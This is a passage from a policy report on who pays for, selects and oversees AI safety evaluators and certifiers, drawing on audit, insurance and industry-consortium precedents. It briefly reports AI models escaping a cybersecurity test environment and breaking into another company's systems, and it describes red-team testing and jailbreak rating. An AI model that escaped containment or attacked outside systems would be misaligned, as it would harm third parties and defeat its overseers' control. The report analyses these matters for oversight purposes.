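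*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) presents a later model in which even a certifier that holds information back gives sellers a reason to improve their products, though they improve them less than they would if buyers knew everything. These models concern certifiers that maximise profit. A charity or a government might publish more, which is one reason to care who founds the body.

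### Choosing among strict and lenient certifiers

If there are several certifiers, a developer can pick the one most likely to approve its system. In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) analysed how sellers choose among certifiers that differ in how far they favour the seller or the user. In their model, the outcome depends partly on how much users already trust the seller.

Suppose buyers will use an AI system only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe, and they know how strict each certifier is. A lenient certifier and a strict one both pass every safe system, but the lenient one also passes half of the unsafe systems, while the strict one passes only a tenth of them.

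| Out of 100 systems | Lenient certifier passes | Share of those that are safe | Strict certifier passes | Share of those that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted developer (70 safe) | 85 | 82% | 73 | 96% |
| Doubtful developer (40 safe) | 70 | 57% | 46 | 87% |

A developer that buyers trust goes to a lenient certifier, because buyers will accept the certificate and more of the developer's systems will pass. A developer that buyers barely trust has to use a strict one, because they would ignore a lenient certificate. So letting companies choose doesn't necessarily drive every certifier towards leniency. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found that higher-quality technical standards tended to go to organisations friendlier to their sponsors, which is consistent with this reasoning.

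But the buyers in this example accept 15 unsafe systems from the trusted developer, and those systems may harm people other than the buyers. The result also requires buyers to know which certifiers are lenient. Hospitals and banks could hardly know that about an AI certifier that opened last year.

In the working-paper version of Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, a sponsor with few certifiers to choose from has to concede more to users than it would like. That favours a single shared body, because developers would have no lenient alternative. But Lizzeri's result suggests that, without competitors, this body might publish only who passed. A founder could avoid both problems by creating one certifier whose rules require it to publish detailed results, though developers might then be less willing to join.

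### What can keep a paid auditor honest

Some auditors in Gujarat reported accurately even when the factories chose and paid them. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared 17 audit firms from the control group of an experiment, where factories still chose and paid their auditors. Most firms underreported pollution, but their accuracy varied widely. Firms at the 75th percentile of accuracy were paid about 12% more per audit than those at the 25th, and their clients received 22% fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues suggest that cleaner factories hired reputable auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

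With so few firms, the difference in pay could easily be due to chance. The explanation also holds only if the regulator knew which auditors were good, as its head said it did. A careful AI developer might likewise choose a demanding evaluator to impress a government or a large customer. Its careless competitors would have no such reason. Reputation also didn't stop most of Gujarat's auditors from slanting their reports.

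Professional standards and legal liability could make false reports riskier for auditors. The US telecommunications agency NTIA favours licences, ethical standards and outside quality checks for AI auditors, and reports a proposal from the charity ForHumanity to make them liable for false assurance of compliance. It also records a warning that formally independent auditors may still be "captured" by whoever pays them. Gujarat had already tried certifying auditors and threatening to withdraw their certification, with poor results. Such a threat works only if someone is likely to discover a false report.

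Repeat business could make an auditor more honest or less. An auditor with many clients risks losing all of them if one false report comes to light, so it should be reluctant to lie for a single fee. But it also has a reason to please a client that keeps coming back. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency got better ratings than observably similar companies, but didn't default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for those companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

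Charging the users of the information also only partly solves the problem, because they can free ride. One investor can pay for a rating and pass it on, or others can copy that investor's trades. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that charging issuers gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having governments sponsor ratings.

Users may also want flattering results. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. A better rating can reduce the capital that financial rules require an investor to set aside for a high-yield bond. Similarly, a hospital that wants to use a cheap AI model might care more about having a certificate to show its insurer than about the test results.

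### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

These cases involve three separate decisions that people often group under the word "independence". If only one of them changes, evaluators still face some of the pressure.

| If the only change is that... | The developer can no longer... | But it can still... |
|---|---|---|
| someone else pays | withhold the fee | choose an evaluator known to be lenient |
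| someone else selects | shop for a lenient evaluator | bargain the fee down until proper testing is impossible |
| the evaluator may publish | bury a bad result | hire a different evaluator next time |

Auditors in Gujarat always sent their reports to the regulator, yet many of the reports were false. A right to report is therefore of limited use when the company still chooses and pays the auditor. A pooled fund, such as the proposed AI Assessment Fund, addresses payment but needs its own rules on selection and publication. A law that licensed private verifiers but let developers choose among them would leave much of the selection problem unsolved.

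In AI, developers have considerable influence over all three decisions. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropies and developers both fund evaluators, and that a confidential contract usually sets each evaluation's scope, the evaluator's access and the right to publish. NTIA warns that nondisclosure agreements could limit what outside testers tell the public. Evaluators also need developers' cooperation to see the next model, so even an evaluator that refuses all payment may soften its findings to avoid losing access.

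Brundage and colleagues mention other funding sources, including insurers, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, a fund run by a regulator and an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best.

Repeating a sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, would also be harder in AI. Brundage and colleagues note that small differences in how evaluators run a test, or in which version of the model they access, can substantially change the results. If a second team got different results, it might be unclear whether the first team had been lenient or had tested a slightly different system. The second team would need the same version of the model and a full record of the original test, and the developer would have to supply both.

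Random assignment also raises practical difficulties. An evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, and replacing it every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where learning about a client takes a lot of work. The developer would also have to accept whichever evaluator it was given. The factories in Gujarat did so because their regulator required it, but a voluntary AI body would need developers to agree before they knew who would inspect them.

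## Insurers and the owners of insured machines

Steam boiler owners and fire insurers lose money when an inspector misses a fault, so they benefit from honest inspections. By contrast, a factory in Gujarat had little to gain from an honest audit of its chimney, because other people breathed the smoke. Boiler owners and fire insurers founded two of the oldest private inspection bodies, and a start-up is now attempting something similar for AI.

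### Boiler owners in Germany

On 28 January 1865, a steam boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, killing the boiler attendant and seriously injuring four men. The boiler had a crack that an inspector could have found. Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856, but the more liberal state of Baden had no inspections. In January 1866, according to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, 22 Baden businessmen founded an association to inspect their own boilers and, under its original articles, insure them. They were copying the boiler owners of Manchester, whose association TÜV NORD describes as the first of its kind in the world.

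Few other owners joined until 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on every boiler operator to do so. The association could then employ its first inspector, Carl Isambert. On his first tour he found design faults and wedged safety valves. He also showed owners how to run their boilers more efficiently. A year later he told the members that no boiler he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding, though he was reporting on his own work. Owners elsewhere evidently wanted the same service, and Germany had twenty such associations within ten years.

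The owners paid because an explosion could wreck their property and kill their workers. Non-members missed little at first, because the association did not yet employ an inspector. From 1868 they missed out on Isambert's inspections and advice, and on any insurance the association arranged. Members gained a stronger benefit around 1900, when the German states began handing their own inspection duties to the associations. This saved the states money and kept officials out of members' factories.

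The associations became the TÜVs, which Germans now know mainly for car inspections. Many car owners ignored the two-yearly inspection after it became compulsory in 1951, until 1961, when a dated sticker on the number plate made lapses visible.

### Underwriters Laboratories

In the United States the money came mostly from fire insurers. William Merrill, an electrical inspector for Boston's fire insurers, proposed that his employers test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they turned him down. Chicago's insurers were more receptive because of the 1893 World's Fair, where miles of new wiring ran through buildings faced with plaster and jute. They considered refusing to cover the fair, hired Merrill to inspect it, and then agreed to insure it partly because of his work, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016).

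Merrill opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station in 1894. *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, an encyclopedia entry, names two regional insurers' associations as the laboratory's first backers, and some electrical manufacturers also supported it. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began contributing, and the laboratory's output rose sharply. In 1895 it carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The National Board later paid for a fireproof building. Merrill eventually estimated the insurers' contribution at $250,000.

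The insurers wanted to pay for fewer fires. An insurer that tested light sockets at its own expense would also have helped every rival that insured a building containing them. But the insurers already had associations for other purposes, so they could share the cost without building an organisation from nothing, which broadly fits Olson's theory.

Manufacturers could sell products the laboratory had not tested, but it would not recommend those products to insurers. The laboratory sent its favourable findings to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins, and in 1906 it began a label service backed by factory inspections. In the early 1920s it also certified aircraft, and owners needed the certificate to get insurance.

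Insurers supported the laboratory directly for more than twenty years, until about 1917. By then manufacturers were willing to pay for its label, and their fees replaced the insurers' money. Few investors in an AI certifier would wait that long for fees to support it.

After the change, the manufacturers whose products Underwriters Laboratories tested paid its fees, so it faced the same temptation to be lenient that corrupted Gujarat's auditors. It had some protection, because manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, and about half failed. Councils that included many prominent insurers also reviewed the findings. Most importantly, the insurers who relied on the label would have paid for the fires if the laboratory had become lenient. Much of this comes from the organisation's own history, so it is better evidence of how the system was meant to work than of how honestly it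 worked.

Insurers' money also influences which dangers an evaluator looks for. In its first report, in March 1894, the laboratory found that a brand of asbestos paper was fireproof. Its later work, and that of insurers and other fire experts, helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools long before people understood how deadly it was to inhale. The tests were right about fire, the loss that fire insurers covered. An AI evaluator backed by insurers could similarly be very good at finding dangers that lead to insured losses and miss all the others.

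### AIUC and its standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures AI agents, systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund or searching a database. Its founders are Rune Kvist, an early employee of the frontier developer Anthropic; Brandon Wang; and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, an AI safety research organisation. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15m in a round led by Nat Friedman's fund NFDG that included Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported that it had raised another $40m by September 2026.

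Venture investors paid founding costs that no customer would have paid, and in return they own part of AIUC, which can sell both certificates and insurance. They need AIUC to grow to recover their money, whereas Chicago's fire insurers could recover theirs through having fewer fires. Mann's stake would also be a conflict of interest if AIUC certified Anthropic's models.

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's guide for applicants, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. Certification applies to a particular agent, which testers put through about 5,000 simulated attacks and awkward situations based on real incidents. They try to make it ignore its restrictions, invent facts or leak data. AI runs and analyses the tests, but people make the final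 check, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, gives a hypothetical example of how a requirement and its test fit together, in which the risk is that an agent will issue a refund without permission. The company must show that it limits the agent's tools and spending and records every tool use. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions anyway.

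AIUC issues the certificate and runs the technical tests at least every quarter, while a separate firm audits the company's controls every year. Schellman, an American compliance firm, became the first authorised auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba, another auditor, has provisional accreditation, and BSI, the British standards body, also offers the audit. The price of a certificate does not appear to be public.

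AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes the first policy linked to the standard. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, passed the tests, and insurers used the results to offer cover for mistakes such as giving a customer false information. AIUC's policies pay out up to $50m per client, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

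By late 2026 the certificate's other holders included the automation company UiPath (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath*, 2026) and the customer-service company Intercom. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, announced its certificate in May. The coding platform Lovable followed in August, with insurance from underwriters at Lloyd's of London (Stan, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, 2026). These companies all sell AI products to businesses, and none is a frontier developer. But AIUC has also given money to AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers.

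The security specialist Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, finds several weaknesses in this design. The applicant chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit, so a company could certify a carefully limited agent and let customers assume the certificate covers its other agents. AIUC also accredits its own auditors, whereas outside bodies accredit the certifiers for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. And AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so it earns more when more applicants pass.

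AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused claims. This is a good answer if AIUC bears much of the loss. But AIUC says "leading insurers" offer the ElevenLabs policy, and Lloyd's underwriters back Lovable's, so it is unclear how much AIUC would pay. A company that mainly earned fees for arranging other insurers' policies would have a much weaker reason to certify strictly, although those insurers would presumably stop working with it after enough bad claims.

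### When an insurer gains from testing

Suppose an insurer covers AI agents at 200 companies, and each company has a 2% chance a year of a $5m loss. The insurer expects to pay $20m a year in claims. If testing and the resulting repairs reduce the chance to 1.5%, expected claims fall by $5m a year. The insurer gains from any such programme that costs less than that, at least until competition forces it to lower its premiums. It also has a reason to want accurate tests, which a certifier funded by fees may not have.

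This reasoning depends on the insurer being able to estimate roughly how likely a loss is. Known AI losses range from C$812, over bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5bn that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. An association at Lloyd's surveyed 144 people in its market and found that most answers rested on opinion because insurers had so little data on how clients use AI. Tests like AIUC's can fill part of this gap by measuring how often an agent fails under attack, but they can't measure how often attackers will try or how much a failure will cost.

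Insurers know even less about frontier models. CSIS cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and worn-out public benchmarks had left the market unable to evaluate these models. A shared evaluator with access to the models would be useful to insurers, but developers would have to grant that access.

Even with good data, an insurer can be ruined if many clients suffer a loss at the same time. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1m loss. It expects to pay $10m a year, and if the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $20m. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and one defect causes all the losses at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1bn about once a century. The average is still $10m a year, but the insurer now needs $1bn in reserve. This gives it more reason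 to test the model, but also good reason to refuse to insure these companies.

Some losses would be larger than everything the responsible company owns, which makes the company what lawyers call judgment-proof. Suppose a frontier developer worth $100bn could spend $2bn on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1tn disaster from 2% to 1%. The precaution would save society $10bn on average. But the developer can lose only $100bn, so the precaution would save it only $1bn on average, and it won't spend the $2bn.

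Insurance is of limited help here, because an insurer's losses from a disaster are capped at the policy limit. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. With that limit, an insurer would save only $3m on average from the precaution. That would pay for some testing, but much less than the danger warrants.

Competitors can also copy what an insurer learns. If the insurer with 200 clients has a fifth of the market, research that reduces everyone's claims by a quarter saves the industry $25m but the insurer only $5m, so it won't pay $8m for that research. It might not even keep the $5m, because rivals that paid nothing could use the findings to offer lower premiums. American car insurers dealt with this by jointly funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

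Cyber insurance suggests that bearing losses may not be enough to make insurers reduce their clients' risks. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about clients' security and often reimbursed ransom payments. The product succeeded commercially but did little to make clients more secure. CSIS attributes this to missing infrastructure, since insurers couldn't inspect clients' systems and didn't pool their data.

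### Insurers' withdrawal from AI

Many insurers have responded to these difficulties by preparing to exclude AI from their policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 American property and casualty insurers had filed for AI exclusions by August 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover merely because someone suing it alleged that AI was used. CSIS reproduces an industry table of 14 kinds of AI risk across eight types of business insurance. The table lists cover as available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90.

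AIG obtained permission to exclude AI from its coverage but has said that it has no current plans to do so, and most existing policies probably still cover AI because they don't mention it. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report that AIUC wrote with insurers, brokers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about whether AI can be insured are exaggerated and expect a specialised market to develop, as one did for cyber risks.

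Insurers' withdrawal of AI cover could help a certifier. While insurers cover AI under ordinary policies without asking about it, a certificate adds nothing to the holder's cover. Once those policies exclude AI, a company that wants cover has to buy it separately, and the new insurer can ask for test results first. AIUC therefore stands to gain from the exclusions if companies buy that cover rather than go without it or use less AI.

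### The case for compulsory insurance

Trout, who works for AIUC, asks when insurance reduces harm rather than merely spreading its cost. Insurance can increase harm because people take less care when someone else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers can counteract this by inspecting clients, making them pay part of each loss, charging riskier ones more, or refusing to cover them. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if these measures reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it.

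Such an effect could be greatest where companies would otherwise take far too little care. Trout gives several reasons to expect this of frontier developers. They may be unable to pay for the worst harms and may expect a government rescue. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Developers also have their own free-riding problem. Safety research is expensive and competitors can use much of what a developer learns from it, so each developer does less of it than would be best for the industry.

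Whether insurers realise that potential depends partly on the market. If many insurers compete for developers' business, each may underprice the risk to win clients. The specialised insurer that Trout recommends, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would have no competitors, so it would keep more of the benefit from its own research, and developers could not threaten to move to a more lenient insurer. Each member of a mutual would also have a reason to support strict inspection of the others, as the nuclear utilities did when they set up their own insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also mentions a mutual of frontier developers as a possible source of cover for catastrophes.

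Trout's proposed legal mandate would cover only catastrophic risks and would rule out pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered using captives. A developer that used one would be nominally insured, but no outsider with money at stake would inspect it.

The mandate would deal with free riding directly, because every covered developer would pay premiums and the insurer could spend part of them on a shared evaluator. But the cover would have to be very large. According to CSIS, the July report sketches a scheme with about $500m of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. In the earlier example, the $2bn precaution would save a $30bn fund $300m on average. That is too little to pay for the precaution but enough for a great deal of testing. A mandate may therefore be better at funding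 evaluation than at making developers act on expensive findings, unless the insurer can also threaten to withdraw cover they need to operate. AIUC could profit from such a law, so Trout's conclusions call for some caution, although this does not refute his arguments.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory liability insurance, modelled on the insurance for nuclear power. CSIS objects that a nuclear accident happens at one known site, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. A law would have to define which failures counted as a single event, and insurers could spend years disputing the definition in court.

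Compulsory insurance is also an alternative to having developers hire their own verifiers. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that developers would shop for lenient verifiers, as bond issuers did with rating agencies, and prefers scrutiny from insurers with capital at risk. CSIS replies that governments would license the verifiers and could forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. Its report received funding from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers. Certifying auditors achieved little in Gujarat, so licensing alone is a weak answer. CSIS's better point is that insurers and verifiers can work together, because an insurer that relies on a verifier's report still risks its own money. Neither Weil's objection nor the evidence from Gujarat counts against letting the insurer choose the verifier.

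### What business customers ask for

For now, companies get certified mainly to help them sell. Fieldguide presented its certificate as proof that it met the standards of customers' security, legal and procurement teams, and Lovable was also trying to satisfy procurement departments. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends AIUC-1 to suppliers whose customers are pressing them to show how they govern AI.

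AIUC has tried to create this demand by involving customers early. It consulted about 250 security and risk executives on the standard, and many of the security chiefs in its consortium work for large companies that buy AI products. A buyer who helped write the requirements is more likely to ask suppliers to meet them. This is a sensible response to the problem Potoski and Prakash identified, that outsiders don't bother to reward certified firms.

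The demand is probably still modest. Zeltser writes that the clearest reason to get certified "would be buyers asking for it", which suggests that many don't yet. Business customers can already ask for proof of insurance, ISO 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a supplier's general controls over its systems. Fieldguide already had an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced a joint AI assurance certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Buyers may give more weight to the AICPA's name than to anything AIUC could say about itself.

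Surveys suggest a larger market. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, over 90% saw a need for cover designed for AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for it. But survey answers don't commit anyone to paying, and companies that want insurance may still buy from uncertified suppliers.

Customers also have much less power over frontier developers than over companies like Fieldguide. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. According to CSIS, even large companies routinely accept conditions from frontier developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because there are so few developers to choose from. A bank can insist on a certificate for a start-up's customer-service agent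 much more easily than it can insist that the developer of the underlying model get one.

Customers also have little reason to demand tests for harms that fall on other people. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it could not have demanded a certificate.

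## Consortia paid for by their members: the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

Insurers and business customers have little influence over frontier developers, but the developers could pay for shared evaluation themselves. They already jointly fund the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum. Many other technology firms, including some that have never trained a frontier model, belong to a wider consortium, MLCommons. Of the two, only MLCommons grades AI models for safety, although the Forum's members make many of the models that worry people most.

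### What the Forum's members pay for

Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and representatives of the members make up its board, according to its *Our mission* page. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports revenue of $2m in the 2024 financial year and $3m in 2025. If fees made up all of the $3m, the six members paid an average of $500,000 each. By comparison, the nuclear utilities gave INPO $11m in 1980 dollars for its first full year.

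The Forum therefore offers little evidence on whether developers would pay for serious testing. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres might pay $500,000 for the publicity alone.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists requirements beyond funding. Applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. They must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a model's release. They must also support outside evaluations and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. This commitment deals with part of Olson's problem, since a member can't easily stop paying as soon as the others have built something useful.

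The clearest benefit reserved for members is information. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to warn each other about weaknesses in their models, attackers, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Suppose one developer discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and it also works on rivals' models. The developer loses little by telling them, and in return it can expect to hear about the jailbreaks they find. A developer outside the agreement may learn of the jailbreak only when someone uses it.

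The warnings that members share are a club good, in the sense that Buchanan's successors use the term, and they give developers a private reason to belong. But that reason is only as strong as the warnings are useful, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that few details of how the sharing works are public. Limiting the warnings to members also has a drawback, because an outsider's unprotected model can hurt people as easily as a member's can. In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

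### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's members have also paid for research that outsiders can use. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with about $12m from the Forum's four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Forum then took over. The fund gave $4m to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2m to 11 in its second, in November 2025.

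One grant helped the non-profit SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs or microscope images. The test measures whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work, a skill that is harder to learn from a textbook than theory. Another grant paid Nemesys Insights for about 1,000 prompts on how someone might use bacteria as a weapon.

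SecureBio's questions are available to developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, whether or not they contributed to the fund. Amazon and Meta, for example, do not appear among its supporters. This is at most mild free riding, since both companies joined the Forum after the fund began.

The donors' role is easier to explain than the companies', because a foundation that wants to reduce AI risk counts it as a gain when others benefit from the research. For the four companies, the whole fund was small, and they also needed better tests for their own models. Their contributions fit Olson's account of small groups, which tend to provide too little of a shared good. About $9m of the $12m has been awarded, and the Forum says it will spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

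### Why the Forum does not certify

The Forum has three official tasks: identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing the science, and sharing information. Certification is not one of them, and the Forum's structure is not well suited to it.

A certifier has to be able to fail an applicant. If the Forum failed one of its six members, that member could leave, and the Forum could lose perhaps a sixth of its budget. Executives from the member's rivals would also have sat on the board that oversaw the decision. If the Forum passed everyone, as it would be under pressure to do, buyers would learn no more from the certificate than from the membership list. Sharing information doesn't create this conflict, because every member can benefit from the same warning.

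Money and access would be obstacles too. A budget of $3m would cover only a small part of the cost of testing six companies' models every few months. Members would also be reluctant to share unreleased models with a body that their competitors help govern.

The Forum writes methods that a certifier could use. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four questions: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily people can use it, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic gets a 0 for added capability, because criminals already sell that service. Because the scores rate jailbreaks and not the overall safety of any company's model, six rivals can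 agree on the method without agreeing on whether any of their models is safe.

### MLCommons and its safety test

MLCommons grew out of a more ordinary commercial need. Chipmakers and cloud companies advertise how fast their machines run AI, but buyers can compare these claims only if everyone runs the same test. Engineers from companies and universities started such a test, MLPerf, in 2018, and in 2020 they set up MLCommons as a non-profit to run it. Its first board included people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia. By late 2024 it had more than 125 members and affiliates, including large companies, start-ups, universities and non-profits.

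In 2023 MLCommons formed a working group on AI safety. The initial participants included Anthropic, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Qualcomm, along with academics, so participants covered part of the cost by contributing staff time. The group produced AILuminate, which MLCommons released in December 2024. It gives a chatbot thousands of prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime and self-harm to bad legal or medical advice. Other AI models judge the answers, and the chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard. The top grade requires that fewer than one answer in a thousand break the rules, or fewer than 12 in 12,000.

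MLCommons wrote about 24,000 prompts and kept half of them secret. Developers can practise on the public half, but the official grade comes from the hidden half. This is close to what Esposito and Zhang recommend for keeping a benchmark useful. Developers can't memorise the answers to the hidden prompts, but because both halves cover the same hazards, training on the public prompts may still improve a model's grade without making it safer in general. A large gap between a model's results on the two halves would also be a warning sign.

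The tested company gets a grade it can show to customers and some idea of which hazards it handles badly. Customers get a comparison they could not easily make from each developer's own tests. Five grades convey less than exact scores would, as in Lizzeri's model of a certifier that reveals as little as it can. But separate grades for 12 hazards reveal much more than a single pass mark.

Companies with no frontier model have a less obvious reason to help pay, since a bank choosing a chatbot, for example, can read the published grades for free. One reason is that a company can join for the speed tests, which directly affect its sales, and the same consortium can then produce a safety test. Olson's by-product theory describes this kind of arrangement. MLCommons already had staff, members and a respected name when it turned to safety, so nobody had to pay again to create an organisation. Companies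 that sell chips or computing also profit when more businesses trust AI enough to buy it, whichever developer makes the model. Companies that help write the test can also make sure it covers the failures their customers ask about.

MLCommons's wide membership gives it some protection from any one developer, because it would lose much less than the Forum if a single member left. But the companies whose models it grades still took part in writing the test. AILuminate's first version also dealt with single questions and answers. It could show whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, but not whether an AI agent will break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. A broad group of technology firms has more reason to pay for chatbot tests than for agent tests, since most of its members sell or use ordinary chatbots.

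### A common fund for assessments

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose turning the Forum's small research fund into a much larger, common AI Assessment Fund. They argue that many evaluators are small and depend on fees from the companies they assess, and that philanthropy is too unpredictable to replace those fees. Evaluators may also own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. The Forum would help start the new fund by bringing the founding companies together and providing the first money.

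Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put leading companies' capital spending at $19bn to $100bn, so each would contribute roughly $10m to $50m, about what a large American company pays its financial auditor. Six contributions would total $60m to $300m, or 20 to 100 times the Forum's revenue in 2025. The amount would rise automatically as developers built more data centres, and foundations could add to it.

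Like the central pool in Gujarat, the fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would need good security and a record of testing AI systems. They would use methods from an approved list that could change with the technology. Those that worked with only one developer would have to rotate after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

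These safeguards are sensible, but the proposal covers who may publish the results in much less detail. The sanctions also may not deter retaliation, because a voluntary fund can only threaten to expel a company that may already want to leave.

A developer that never joins is the larger problem. Suppose, as before, that every $10m of evaluation gives each of five developers $4m of benefit, and that their capital spending ranges from $20bn to $100bn. If all five contribute, the fund collects $150m and each gets $60m of benefit. The table shows each developer's benefit minus its own contribution, both if everyone pays and if it alone stays out.

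| Capital spending | Contribution | Net gain if all five pay | Net gain if it alone stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $50m | $10m | $40m |
| $80bn | $40m | $20m | $44m |
| $60bn | $30m | $30m | $48m |
| $40bn | $20m | $40m | $52m |
| $20bn | $10m | $50m | $56m |

All five developers are better off with the fund than without it, but each would be better off still if it stayed out and the others paid. The largest would gain $30m by staying out and the smallest $6m, so a certificate worth $7m to every holder would keep only the smallest in the fund. The biggest contributors would leave first. In Olson's account, a large member pays because it gains the most from the shared good, but here larger developers contribute more without benefiting more.

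The arrangement works better if the certificate is worth more to larger developers, which could happen if they have more customers who want one. In this example it would have to be worth 0.03% of capital spending. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will provide such a benefit by charging assessed companies much less, though they accept that this would need clearer liability laws. They also note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for independent assessments in some situations. A developer that needs an assessment anyway loses less by contributing.

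Capital spending is also a weak basis for the fee. A developer that rents its computing may record much of the cost as an operating expense, so it could owe far less than a rival that trained a similar model in its own data centres. A fee based on total computing spending would be harder to avoid, but the companies would have to disclose that spending to the fund.

The fund would have to decide what to do about models whose developers don't pay. It could test the public versions anyway, which would protect the public and stop those developers from avoiding test results altogether. But contributors would then be paying to test their competitors' products, and the fund would have only the access any customer has. If it ignored those models, it might miss the riskiest ones.

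### A self-regulator that developers must join

Compulsory membership would deal with free riding directly. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm must belong to it to trade securities. Thomas, a Harvard law student, describes in detail how it works and proposes a version for AI.

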